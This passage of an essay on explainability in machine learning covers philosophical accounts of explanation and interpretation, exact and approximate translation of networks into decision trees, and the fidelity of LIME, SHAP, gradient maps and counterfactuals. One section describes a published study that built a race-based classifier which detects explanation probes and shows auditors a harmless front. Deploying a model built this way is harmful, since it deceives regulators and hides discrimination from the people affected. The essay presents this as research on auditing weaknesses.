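Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, make the simpler complaint that the distinction is "rather stipulative". Computer scientists work hard to make networks explainable, which suggests that they do not think the task is trivial. They usually start with a model that they want to understand, not an explanation that they want to make clearer. Beisbart and Räz would rather treat explainability and interpretability as the same thing and define both in terms of understanding. They add that a person may understand a whole subject without having an explanation of any particular fact, which conflicts with the claim that understanding always requires an explanation. But the indefeasibility thesis could survive without that claim, since it requires only that people can have an explanation without understanding it.

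Some definitions of explanation in computer science rule out the thesis. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) defines an explanation as a model that closely matches a black box over some range of inputs and whose complexity stays below a set limit. A full list of a network's weights matches the network perfectly but would exceed any limit a person could cope with. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) proposes a criterion that simple regression models meet and very large ones do not, although both are weighted sums. Sparse neural networks may meet it, but most dense ones, in which nearly every node connects to every node in the next layer, do not.

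Erasmus and colleagues could answer that these are definitions of an understandable explanation. Both sides agree that the weights determine the label and that nobody can follow how, so the dispute is largely about whether to call a statement of the weights an "explanation". For a hospital deciding what to ask of a supplier, these agreed facts matter more than the choice of word.

### Unification

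Another objection comes from the philosophy of science. Prasetya (2022), in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, accepts that complexity makes no difference on the four accounts above, but points out that Erasmus and colleagues left out a fifth, Philip Kitcher's unificationist account. On this account, scientists explain the world by deriving many different facts from a few patterns of argument.

Kitcher defines a pattern as an argument with blanks, along with instructions for filling them. With Newton's laws, for example, a physicist can fill in masses, positions and velocities to derive the orbits of planets, the paths of cannonballs and the rise of the tides. A set of patterns unifies more if it yields a wider range of conclusions and contains fewer patterns. It also unifies more if its patterns are stringent, meaning they strictly limit what can go into the blanks.

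Prasetya applies these criteria to the breast-density classifier. Its blanks are stringent, since only pixel values can fill them. But its conclusions are all about breast tissue, and deriving them takes a vast number of premises, because each weight is a separate premise. The weights could all be joined into one premise, but Prasetya dismisses this as gerrymandering. On the unificationist account, therefore, complexity does matter, and the classifier is not explainable.

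One could question how Prasetya counts patterns. Newton's laws need a separate mass for every planet, yet nobody counts each mass as another law. If the weights were also treated as blanks to be filled in, the classifier would need only a few patterns, such as "multiply each input by its weight, add the results and a constant, and replace a negative total with zero". These patterns would also cover many other networks and so yield a wider range of conclusions. But they would no longer be stringent. As Erasmus and colleagues note, networks can approximate any continuous function, so with suitable weights the patterns would yield almost any classification. Prasetya's verdict therefore probably stands, but because the patterns lack stringency rather than because there are too many.

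Erasmus and Brunet (2022), in *Interpretability and Unification*, concede that a description of a network can make a body of explanations less unified, but they maintain that the description is still an explanation. Kitcher counts only deductive arguments as explanations, and Prasetya has already granted that a complex argument can still be deductive. An argument from a less unifying set may give less understanding, but Erasmus and Brunet think unificationists should still accept it as an explanation.

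This reply may let too many arguments count as explanations. If an argument only has to belong to a set that unifies to some extent, it is hard to see what the account would exclude. Even the deduction of a flagpole's height from its shadow belongs to such a set. A unificationist who wants to reject that deduction needs a stricter test, which the classifier's weights might also fail.

Erasmus and Brunet's second reply is more convincing. They argue that unification is a standard for whole theories, whereas the other four accounts apply to single explanations. On this view, we should ask whether research on neural networks is becoming more unified, and they see some evidence that it is. Researchers use the same training method, gradient descent, for very different systems, and the ResNet-18 design can also sort everyday photographs into more than a thousand categories. But this would explain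 why networks of this kind can learn to classify images, which would not help a radiologist who wants to know about one mammogram.

Prasetya also doubts that explanation and understanding can be separated as neatly as Erasmus and colleagues suggest. Unificationists believe in an objective kind of understanding, which comes from organising beliefs efficiently and does not depend on anyone's psychology. Both sides still agree that asking whether AI systems are explainable is too vague, and that it is better to ask in what sense they are.

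### Laws, causes and general behavior

In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez criticizes the argument more broadly and concludes that it is either trivial or false. It is trivial if an explanation is whatever produces the output, since something always does, and false if an explanation has to be a true description that people can give. Erasmus and colleagues have already rejected the trivial reading, so they and Páez disagree about the second.

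One of Páez's objections is that weights are not laws. Hempel required laws to be general, and excluded any statement equivalent to a finite list of particular facts. The weights of the breast-density classifier are such a list. This objection seems right about what Erasmus and colleagues wrote, but their argument can be repaired. The weights could count as particular facts, along with the pixel values, and the general premise could be the rule that every node of this type follows, whatever its weights. The label would still follow from the premises. Critics might reply that the rule is mathematical and not a law of nature. If so, the explanation would also have to state that working computers reliably carry out such rules.

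Páez also points out that a network is nonlinear, so the effect of one input depends on all the others and no single law can express it. The small infection network is nonlinear too, since a faster pulse raises one patient's score and lowers another's, but every score still follows from its nine numbers. Nonlinearity makes the deduction longer and harder to follow, a drawback that Erasmus and colleagues already accept.

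The statistical explanation is more vulnerable. Hempel wanted to explain individual events, whereas Erasmus and colleagues explain an overall rate of accuracy, and Páez complains that they never say how details of training could amount to statistical laws. Theorems known as PAC learning bounds are candidates for such laws. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that they help to explain why networks often do better on new cases after training on more data. But it calls the bounds loose, so they could hardly explain why the classifier agreed with radiologists 77% of the time and not 60%.

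On causes, Páez argues that describing nodes as passing signals to each other is only an analogy. A network is a piece of mathematics, and numbers do not travel through space as sound waves do. The computer's circuits are physical, but different runs of the same program may use different components. Páez sees no way to match events in the circuits to steps in the mathematics.

This is a fair objection to using Salmon's account, but there are other accounts of causation. James Woodward's bases causal explanation on claims about what would happen if something were different. For example, if someone overwrote the value of node A with zero while the small network was running, the first patient's score would drop from 0.88 to 0.12. Páez agrees that an account like Woodward's would suit networks better. Erasmus and colleagues left Woodward's account out because it includes judgments about how deep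 or satisfying an explanation is, which they want to keep separate from whether something is explainable. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) defends a related approach, in which researchers map the steps of an algorithm onto a network's internal states. It argues that for one precisely defined behavior of one system, it is hard to imagine what more anyone could demand of an explanation.

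Páez's remaining complaint about the four accounts is that they explain single events but not a model's behavior as a whole. Simpler stand-ins for the model could describe its general behavior, but they are never exactly true of it. Hempel and Oppenheim themselves admitted that they could not say how to explain general laws. Páez compares a trained model to a law of nature in this complaint but says in the one about weights that there is nothing general in the model, so the two complaints are in some tension.

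General statements about a small network's behaviour can follow from its weights. At a temperature of 37 °C, for example, the infection score falls as the pulse rises from 80 to 110, and then climbs. Anyone can deduce this from the nine numbers, and it covers an unlimited number of possible patients. Similar deductions may be possible for a ResNet-18, but with millions of weights it is hard even to know which general statements to look for.

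### Whether anyone can check the weights

Páez's most serious objection is that nobody can verify the explanation. An explanation has to be true, but according to Páez nobody can confirm the values of a network's weights, because there is no direct access to its hidden layers (those between input and output). Páez holds that a true description exists but is "forever inaccessible to human subjects".

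In support of this, Páez cites a textbook passage on identifiability. A model is identifiable if enough training data would rule out all but one setting of its weights, and neural networks usually are not. In the small infection network, for example, doubling the three numbers that determine node A's value would double that value. Halving the weight that leads from A to the output would cancel this out, and every patient would get the same score as before. Nobody could tell from the scores alone which version a hospital was using, however many patients it had.

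But the textbook passage is about inferring weights from data, and the people who trained the network don't need to do that. Training produces one set of weights, which they save in a file and the computer uses whenever it scores a patient. Anyone with the file can see whether the weight leading from node A is 2 or 1. They can also calculate a node's value by hand and compare it with the program's. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, stress that researchers know a network's weights and design exactly, can repeat any experiment perfectly, and can change the network at any point. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* likewise calls neural networks "structurally transparent", even though their workings elude understanding. So Páez's claim is wrong for a network whose weights are in a readable file.

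The claim does hold for many people outside the company or laboratory that built a model. A hospital that receives only scores from Epic's newer sepsis model cannot check a description of how it works. Even if the company supplied a file, the hospital would need some assurance that it matched the version in use. But these obstacles come from secrecy, and would be just as great for a model with nine weights. A file also cannot rule out a fault in a particular run, such as the bits flipped by cosmic rays in Creel's telescope example.

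A better version of the worry concerns descriptions that are simpler than a full list of weights. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe a case from mechanistic interpretability, the research that tries to work out what the parts of a trained network compute. Two groups studied the same algorithmic task and gave explanations of the same model that both appeared valid but proposed inconsistent mechanisms. Finding out which of the two mechanisms, if either, the model's weights carried out would take further experiments, because reading the file would show only the weights themselves.

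## Interpretation as making an explanation easier to understand

The two groups that proposed inconsistent mechanisms for the same model both had access to its weights, but they wanted a shorter account that a person could use. Erasmus and colleagues would call this interpretation, since it aims to make an explanation easier to understand. They call the original explanation the interpretandum and the one that replaces it the interpretans. The process of interpretation shows how the two are related.

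Strictly speaking, people interpret an explanation of a network, not the network itself. An explanation that is already clear is trivially interpretable, because it can serve as its own interpretation.

### Total or partial, local or global, approximative or isomorphic

A total interpretation changes the explanandum, the explanans and the process that connects them. The earlier replacement of v with "radiologically white tissue" is total if v appeared in all three. A partial interpretation keeps the explanandum but changes the explanans, the process or both. If a mathematician found a short proof of the four-color theorem from the same axioms, only the process connecting the axioms to the theorem would change, and it would be easier to follow.

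A total interpretation might not help, because it explains something different from what the original explanation did. Suppose a developer explains why a network responds to white tissue, but a radiologist would rather know why it responds to dense tissue. An explanation in terms of density helps only if whiteness and density are closely related. Erasmus and colleagues recommend looking for explanations that are equivalent to the original or approximate it, but they accept that even a close relationship does not guarantee understanding.

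A local interpretation explains only some of what the original explanation does. For example, Newton's law of gravity, together with the planets' masses and the distances between them, explains the force between the planets in each of their 28 pairs. Someone who cares only about the seven pairs that include Earth can use a narrower law about Earth. "Local" is comparative, so the explanation about Earth is local relative to the one about all the planets, but global relative to one about Earth and Mars alone.

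Erasmus and colleagues also imagine a network that has learned to output |x|, the size of a number without its sign. It could do this with two nodes like those in the infection network. Node A computes x and node B computes −x, each replacing a negative value with zero, and the output node adds the results. An input of 3 gives 3 + 0, and an input of −3 gives 0 + 3. If we only want to explain the outputs for positive inputs, we can leave out node B because it is always zero. The explanation then becomes f(x) = x, which is right for every positive number, but for an input of −3 it gives −3 instead of the network's output of 3.

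Other interpretations are only roughly right even where they apply. An approximative interpretation replaces the original function with one whose outputs are similar. For example, the curve x² has a slope of 2 at x = 1, so near that point we can replace it with the line 2x − 1. The error is (x − 1)², which is 0.01 at x = 1.1 and 1 at x = 2. Gambhir and colleagues compare LIME, a method that fits a simple model around a single case, to this kind of approximation.

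Erasmus and colleagues require explanations to be true, but the line matches the curve only approximately. One solution is to include the error in the explanation. For example, it is true that the curve stays within 0.01 of the line between 0.9 and 1.1. For a large network, though, proving a limit on the error is usually much harder than finding an approximation. Páez would rather drop the requirement of truth and ask whether the approximation is "true enough" for the user's purpose.

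An isomorphic interpretation has no error because it expresses the same function in another form. Erasmus and colleagues compare this to translation. A person who cannot follow a sentence in one language may understand its equivalent in another.

The infection network has an equivalent of this kind. Let T and P be its temperature and pulse inputs, on the same scales as before. Node A is above zero when T + P > 3, and node B is above zero when P > T. Once we know which nodes are above zero, we can combine all the weights into one formula for the sum that goes into the logistic function.

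| Is T + P more than 3? | Is P more than T? | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 3T + P − 7 |
| Yes | No | 2T + 2P − 7 |
| No | Yes | T − P − 1 |
| No | No | −1 |

The first patient, with T = 2 and P = 3, belongs in the top row and gets 6 + 3 − 7 = 2, as before. The table gives every patient the same score as the network, but shows much more clearly that a faster pulse raises the score in the first two rows, lowers it in the third and makes no difference in the last.

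### Copying a network into a decision tree

The table is a small decision tree, a model that applies a series of tests to an input. Each path through the tests ends in a leaf, which gives the output. Erasmus and colleagues suggest that trees are popular for interpreting networks because people are used to tree-like structures in everyday life.

This exact translation also works for larger networks of this type. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) describes an algorithm that turns each node into a question, so a network with n nodes becomes a tree n questions deep, and each question can double the number of leaves. *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) shows that M nodes can represent a tree with 2^M leaves, so twenty nodes can represent more than a million leaves. *Towards Interpretable ANNs*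 (2020) presents another exact algorithm and also finds that the tree grows exponentially with the size of the network.

Some of those leaves may be impossible to reach. If a network has two inputs and a single layer of thirty nodes, each question corresponds to a straight line on a graph of the inputs. Thirty lines can divide the graph into at most 466 regions, far fewer than the roughly one billion combinations of answers. But a network that reads mammograms has many thousands of inputs, so this geometric limit is too high to be useful.

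The questions are also hard to read. "Is T + P more than 3?" is manageable, but the equivalent question about a mammogram would involve a weighted sum of many pixels. In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that their exact trees may be too complex to understand. They use the trees to calculate how important each input is, and offer those numbers as the explanation.

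An ordinary decision tree, which asks about one input at a time, can be harder to read than a rule that adds the inputs together. The hospital score with five named inputs, where three or more points count as high risk, takes one line to state as a sum. A tree that asks about each input in turn, and stops as soon as the result is settled, has 20 leaves. With 21 inputs and a threshold of 11, the rule still fits on one line, but the tree needs 705,432 leaves. *On Translations between ML Models for XAI Purposes* (de Colnet and Marquis, 2023) uses this kind of majority vote to prove that exact translation into a tree can make a model grow faster than any fixed power of its original size. A single node in a network can compute a majority vote, so in this case the network is far easier to read than the tree.

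Even a single path through a decision tree can be misleading. Suppose a patient has a fever and a fast pulse, is not breathing fast, and has had recent surgery. The path to "high risk" includes all four answers, although the tree would classify the patient as high risk even if they were breathing fast. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022) finds that trees almost always have paths with more conditions than a rigorous explanation needs.

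Because of these problems, developers often settle for an approximate copy of the network. They feed it many inputs, inventing them if necessary, and record its outputs. They then train a tree on these pairs as if the network's outputs were the right answers. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) lists a 1995 program called TREPAN among the early examples. Trees can approximate any continuous function to any accuracy, so a developer with enough invented data can make the copy as faithful as required by letting the tree grow.

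*Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) expresses the choice as a formula. The developer looks for the copy that minimizes

(mismatch with the model) + λ × (complexity of the copy),

where complexity might be the depth of a tree or the number of rules. A large λ gives a short tree that is often wrong about the network, and a small λ gives a faithful tree that may be too long to read.

Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, compared the accuracy of small decision trees with that of neural networks. Their network recognized 99.21% of handwritten digits correctly. A tree eight questions deep reached 94.45% when they trained it on the correct labels alone, and 96.76% when they trained it on a mixture of those labels and the network's predictions. On a dataset of capital letters, the tree reached only 81.0%, compared with 95.9% for the group of networks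 it imitated. Erasmus and colleagues cite this work for the claim that copies of useful networks tend to be "very large". But Frosst and Hinton chose the size of each tree in advance, so they measured how much accuracy a small tree loses, not how large a faithful one would have to be. The mathematical results are better evidence for the claim about size.

Accuracy also differs from fidelity, since a copy can be right where the original is wrong. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) measured fidelity directly for a decision tree trained to copy a program that reconfigures an electricity grid. The tree had 100 leaves and was up to 18 questions deep. It chose the program's preferred action in 78.3% of test states, so anyone using it to predict the program's actions would be wrong about one time in five. A larger model can achieve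 high fidelity but does not always do so. A collection of 100 trees with 190,628 nodes matched the program's preferred action in 63.3% of test states. Dmitruka and Freivalds think this is because they sampled the training answers at random from the program's range of possible actions, and the larger model averaged over the inconsistencies.

Not every network needs an enormous tree. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) shows that researchers can efficiently extract a tree from a network if the network's internal values encode the tree's intermediate steps linearly. It is less clear how often networks trained on images learn something like a small tree.

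Erasmus and colleagues recognize that as a copy becomes more faithful, it loses any clarity it gained by leaving things out. Its only remaining advantage is that people may find a tree more familiar than a network.

### The dispute over which comes first

On this theory, explanation comes before interpretation, because there has to be an explanation to interpret. Gambhir and colleagues put interpretation first, because in their sense of explainability, a person must identify some part or behavior of a model before relating it to anything scientists know. They conclude that, in general, "explainable-but-not-interpretable models do not exist".

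They reach this conclusion by going through the four possible combinations of interpretability and explainability. Newtonian gravity and shallow decision trees are both interpretable and explainable. The early layers of an image network can be interpretable without being explainable, because researchers can display the patterns a layer responds to but often cannot match them to anything physical.

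Gambhir and colleagues' main candidate for a model that is explainable but not interpretable is a prediction in quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that holds atomic nuclei together. Physicists calculate such predictions as a series of corrections, and the number of "loops" indicates how far they have carried the series. At ten loops, the integrals are nearly impossible to calculate. Physicists could still identify some features of the result, such as how it depends on the strength of the force, and trace them back to the theory. Gambhir and colleagues count this as partial interpretation, so the example does not contradict their rule.

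For the last combination, neither interpretable nor explainable, Gambhir and colleagues give the examples of proprietary language models, whose users cannot inspect them, and AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold is an awkward choice because, by their own account, it is somewhat interpretable and somewhat explainable. They say that its predictions are anchored in biochemistry. Parts of a protein that lie close together tend to have related histories of mutation, and AlphaFold's designers built this fact into the program. They add that nobody could point this out without having interpreted some of AlphaFold's structure.

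Much of the conflict with Erasmus and colleagues is over the word "explanation". A group studying the infection network might start with its nine numbers and the rules of arithmetic, and notice that node A responds to fever and a fast pulse together. A doctor might then connect this with medical knowledge about infection. The discovery about node A is an interpretation under both theories. Erasmus and colleagues use "explanation" for the numbers the group started with, while Gambhir and colleagues use it for what the doctor added. The group can work in the same order under either theory.

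Researchers disagree about whether an explanation needs domain knowledge. Erasmus and colleagues can explain a label by deducing it from a network's weights, without knowing anything about breasts. For Gambhir and colleagues, there is no explanation until someone relates the model to existing science. The disagreement matters most when a model has found something new. Gambhir and colleagues imagine giving Isaac Newton a formula that a program extracted from data, which adds a small unfamiliar term to the usual expression for gravitational energy. Newton could read the formula and calculate with it, but could not tell whether the extra term was a mistake or a discovery. On Erasmus and colleagues' theory, he would have an explanation of every number the formula produced, but on Gambhir and colleagues' theory he would not have one yet.

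Interpretation also probably doesn't always have to come before explanation. Physicists often train a network to imitate a slow simulation. They may not know how the network works, but they can explain its outputs using the physics in the simulation, as long as they have tested where the network fails to match it. Gambhir and colleagues say that this testing provides some interpretability. If it does, their rule that interpretation must come first is almost true by definition, because nobody could explain a model's outputs without having observed something about its behavior. If interpretability instead means understanding how the model works, the network seems to be a counterexample, because physicists can explain its outputs by knowing what it imitates.

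### Who decides what is easier to understand

Erasmus and colleagues do not say how to tell whether an interpretation has improved someone's understanding. Applying their theory requires first deciding which features of an explanation provide understanding, and they leave that question to the social sciences. They mention experiments in which people coped well with short lists of rules and with linear models, but warn against assuming that only simple models can be understood. If a system had to be clear to every clinician, patient and member of the public, developers might have to simplify it until it no longer worked well.

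Gambhir and colleagues also regard interpretability as subjective, since the user decides what they can interpret. But they compare it to a model's description length, which is roughly the length of the shortest program that could reproduce the model. The two ideas can conflict. A very short program could print the tree with 705,432 leaves, so the tree is simple by this measure, but no doctor could read it.

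Páez proposes testing what people can do with an explanation, such as predict what the model will do next. In a 2021 experiment by van der Waa and colleagues that Páez describes, participants who saw the rules behind a system's advice became better at identifying which factor had decided a particular piece of advice, but no better at predicting the advice in new situations. Whether the rules made the system easier to understand depends on which of these abilities counts as understanding. A patient who wants to know why they received a recommendation may only need to identify the deciding factor, while a doctor who has to anticipate the system's mistakes needs to be able to predict its advice.

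## How explanations of opaque models are computed, and how faithful they are

People can find an explanation clear, and even act on it successfully, when it misdescribes the model, so its fidelity to the model has to be tested separately. Common post-hoc methods include feature attributions and counterfactuals. Feature attributions, such as LIME, Shapley values and gradient heat maps, give each input a number for its share in an output. A counterfactual describes a change to the inputs that would have altered the output.

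### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which works on any model that accepts inputs and returns outputs.

Suppose a model reads a patient's notes and estimates the probability of flu. LIME divides the notes into parts that a person would recognize, such as words. For an image, the parts are patches of similar pixels. LIME makes thousands of copies with some parts missing and records the model's output for each. It then fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum, to those outputs, giving more influence to the copies that most resemble the original. The result is a short list of parts with weights. In Ribeiro and colleagues' illustration, "sneeze" and "headache" count towards flu and "no fatigue" counts against it.

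In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimizes

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))².

Here f is the black box, z is an altered copy, and z′ is the list of parts that the copy still contains. The weight π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues made the penalty infinite for any explanation that uses more than a set number of words. Like the formula for copying a network into a tree, this one balances mismatch against complexity, but only near one case.

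Someone has to choose how wide that neighborhood is, and the choice can change the explanation. In the small infection network, a faster pulse raises the score of the patient at 39 °C with a pulse of 110. A wide neighborhood would also include patients without a fever, whose scores a faster pulse can lower, so the weight on the pulse could shrink or change sign. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that if a model labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", removing patches of the image will not reveal the reason. They add that a weighted sum may fit badly where the model is highly nonlinear, although LIME can measure and report the fit.

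### Shapley values

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing the proceeds of a joint project among its participants. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied it to machine learning under the name SHAP. SHAP treats the model's inputs as the participants and divides among them the difference between the model's output for a given case and its average output.

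Let v(S) be the model's expected output when only the inputs in the set S are known, and let F be the set of all inputs. The share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. In words, we reveal the inputs one at a time, note how much the output moves when we reveal i, and average over all the possible orders.

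Two invented models estimate a patient's risk from age and blood pressure:

| What the model knows | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither input | 10% | 10% |
| Age only | 20% | 28% |
| Blood pressure only | 14% | 22% |
| Both | 40% | 40% |

In the first model, age adds 10 points if we reveal it first (from 10% to 20%) and 26 if we reveal it second (from 14% to 40%), for an average of 18. Blood pressure adds 4 points if we reveal it first and 20 if we reveal it second, for an average of 12. In the second model, age adds 18 points and blood pressure adds 12 in either order. Both models therefore get the same explanation, 18 points for age and 12 for blood pressure.

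But if we remove the blood pressure factor, the risk falls to 20% in the first model and only to 28% in the second. A doctor who read "12 points for blood pressure" would probably expect 28% in both models. The explanation applies the Shapley rule correctly, but it does not show how the model works. In the first model, the two factors together add 16 points more than the sum of their separate effects, and the Shapley rule gives half of these extra points to each factor.

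Jessica, a contributor to a Columbia University statistics blog, describes a talk in which the computer scientist Ulrike von Luxburg discussed a remedy, extended Shapley values, which add terms for combinations of inputs. With one such term, the first model's explanation becomes 10 points for age, 4 for blood pressure and 16 for the combination, while the second's stays at 18 for age and 12 for blood pressure, with 0 for the combination. The extended values recover a model exactly if they include combinations as large as the largest the model uses. But thirty inputs have more than a billion combinations, so the guarantee is most useful for simple models, and those least need explaining.

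Lundberg and Lee argue for Shapley values on the grounds that no other additive attribution has three properties at once: the shares add up to the output, a missing input gets nothing, and an input's share never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more. These properties don't determine how to run the model when only some inputs, such as a patient's age, are known. Most models need every input, so we have to fill in the patient's blood pressure, using readings from either all patients or only those of the same age. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two choices agree only when the inputs are independent, and blood pressure tends to rise with age. Using everyone's readings can produce combinations of age and blood pressure that hardly ever occur. If we use only readings from patients of the same age, age can get a share even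 when the model ignores it, because it helps predict blood pressure.

The number of sets of inputs also doubles with each added input, and passes a million at twenty inputs. Software therefore usually estimates Shapley values from a sample of the sets. Kernel SHAP, one of Lundberg and Lee's methods, fits a weighted sum as LIME does, but it weights the sampled sets so that the sum's coefficients approach the Shapley values.

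### Gradient heat maps

Someone who has a neural network's weights can calculate its gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each input changes slightly. For inputs close to those of the patient at 39 °C with a pulse of 110, the sum that goes into the logistic function is 3T + P − 7, where T and P are the network's temperature and pulse inputs. The gradient of this sum is therefore 3 for temperature and 1 for pulse. For an image, the computer works backwards through the layers to find the gradient for every pixel, and a heat map displays them as colors.

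A gradient describes only the effect of very small changes to the input. If a score is already close to 1, where the logistic function is almost flat, the gradient of the score is close to zero even for the inputs that made it high. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes several variants, some of which address this problem. One multiplies each gradient by the input. Integrated gradients averages the gradients along a straight line from a baseline, such as a black image, to the real image, and multiplies each average by the total change in that pixel. SmoothGrad averages the maps of several noisy copies of the image. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it works backward through the network, and GradCAM produces a coarser map from the last pattern-detecting layer.

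### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation shows what would have had to be different for the model to give another result. The computer searches for the input x′ that is closest to the real input x among those that produce a different result.

Suppose the infection network raises an alarm when the score is above 0.5. The feverish patient's score was 0.88. The network would not have raised the alarm if the patient had had the same pulse and a temperature just below 38.3 °C, or the same temperature and a pulse just below 95 beats per minute. If we measure distance in the network's own units, the nearest counterfactual changes both, to just under 38.4 °C and 108 beats per minute. In other units, a different counterfactual might be nearest.

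All three statements are exactly true of the network, and a patient could understand any of them, but they leave out almost everything else about how it works. They also concern the score rather than the illness, so a drug that lowered the fever would silence the alarm without curing an infection. Advice based on a counterfactual is also tied to one model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) observes that if a lender switches to another model that makes the same predictions, applicants may have to change different things to get a different answer.

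### Heat maps that ignore the model

A heat map that convincingly outlines a bird may not depend on the network it is meant to explain, because software that only detects edges can produce a convincing outline too. Adebayo and colleagues devised two tests of whether a map depends on the network. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. In the second, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorized more than 95% of the labels, then compared its maps with those of one trained on the correct labels.

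When the model's weights were randomized, maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed a great deal, as they should, but maps from guided backpropagation hardly changed. With integrated gradients, the outline of the bird survived the randomization of many layers, but the rank correlation between the new and original patterns of pixels counting for and against the label fell to about zero. Anyone who judged these maps by eye could have missed that change.

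*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that the results of this test depend on the task. Guided backpropagation passed when the images contained several objects and only one determined the label. The test is still in use, and *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it as a measure of fidelity.

Newer methods differ widely in how much their maps change when a network's weights are randomized. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) randomized a whole network and compared its method's maps of 100 photographs before and after. The correlation was 0.28, and the highlighted regions shared 4% of their combined area. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomized the last three layers of a network and found that maps from a method called SplitLRP kept a rank correlation of about 1.00. Those maps could hardly help a developer see why the network chose a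 label, since they look the same when the layers that choose it are random. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a map can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels.

### Models built to fool LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP explain a model by testing it on altered cases, many of which don't resemble any real person. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) exploited this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. Using records of 6,172 defendants in Florida, they built a classifier that predicted reoffending from race alone. They then added a detector for altered cases. Whenever it recognized one, the prediction came instead from a harmless classifier that used a made-up feature unrelated to race.

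LIME ranked the made-up feature first for every defendant in the test set, and SHAP ranked something other than race first for 84% of them. The deception also worked on a dataset about crime in US communities (100% for both methods) and on one about German borrowers (91% for LIME and 85% for SHAP). The disguised classifier used against LIME matched the racist one on every real case. The one used against SHAP matched it on 91% of real defendants, and on 75% and 80% of cases in the other two datasets, because the detector sometimes mistook real cases for altered ones.

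*SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defense against such models. According to Jessica, von Luxburg thinks there is little point in trying to guarantee good explanations when the company supplying them has a reason to hide something, because the company can choose among many methods and settings. A regulator who suspected racial bias could compare the model's predictions for real defendants of different races, because the disguise has to leave most of those predictions unchanged for the classifier to do what its owner wants.

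### Explanations that disagree

Honest developers have to choose among methods too. The infection network is small enough to apply several of them by hand to the feverish patient. In the table below, the baseline is a patient at 37 °C with a pulse of 80, and the numbers are shares of the sum that goes into the logistic function.

| Method | Temperature | Pulse |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 1 |
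| Gradient times input | 6 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients | 3.6 | −0.6 |
| Shapley values | 3 | 0 |

The pulse counts for the alarm under the gradient, against it under integrated gradients, and not at all under the Shapley value. All three results are correct. The gradient describes the effect of small changes near the patient. Integrated gradients also covers the path from the baseline to the patient, and for the first 60% of that path a faster pulse lowers the sum. The Shapley value averages a fall of 3, from adding the fast pulse to a patient without a fever, and a rise of 3, from adding it to a patient with one.

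Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. They then compared six methods on four datasets. For a network with seven inputs, trained on data about defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for some people. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP largely agreed about patches (a rank correlation of 0.90), but integrated gradients and SmoothGrad were almost uncorrelated across pixels (0.001). When shown conflicting explanations, practitioners relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favorite method, or said they didn't know what to do in 86% of their responses.

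Recent studies still find that explanations vary with the method and with how the inputs are represented. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit risk, found that LIME and SHAP shared eight of their ten most important inputs, but LIME's top input ranked eleventh under SHAP. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) grouped people's ages into bands without changing the classifier. In 45% to 94% of cases, depending on the conditions, the SHAP value for age changed greatly while the predicted class stayed the same. But the ranking of the inputs barely moved, and the top three were typically identical, so for that classifier at least, the ranking was more reliable than the exact values. LIME was also 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP when Patel repeated the same calculation.

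Two models can make the same predictions in different ways, so their explanations can differ even if both are faithful. Thackshanaramana compared pairs of models that made identical predictions, across 24 datasets. In 35.4% of the pairs, the rank correlation between the two models' SHAP values was below 0.5. This should worry anyone who treats an explanation of one model as a fact about the applicant or the disease.

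Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) that some of this instability is unavoidable. Suppose a lender's model uses income and the ratio of debt to income, which are closely correlated. One training run may produce a model that relies mostly on income, and the next a model that relies mostly on the ratio. A faithful ranking of the inputs by importance then has to change when the lender retrains the model, unless it ranks the two inputs as tied. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Averaging SHAP values over at least 25 models cut the rate of reversals to below 1% but produced more ties. The average may be a better guide to the data, but it may not describe the single model that a lender normally uses.

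### What users can infer from an attribution

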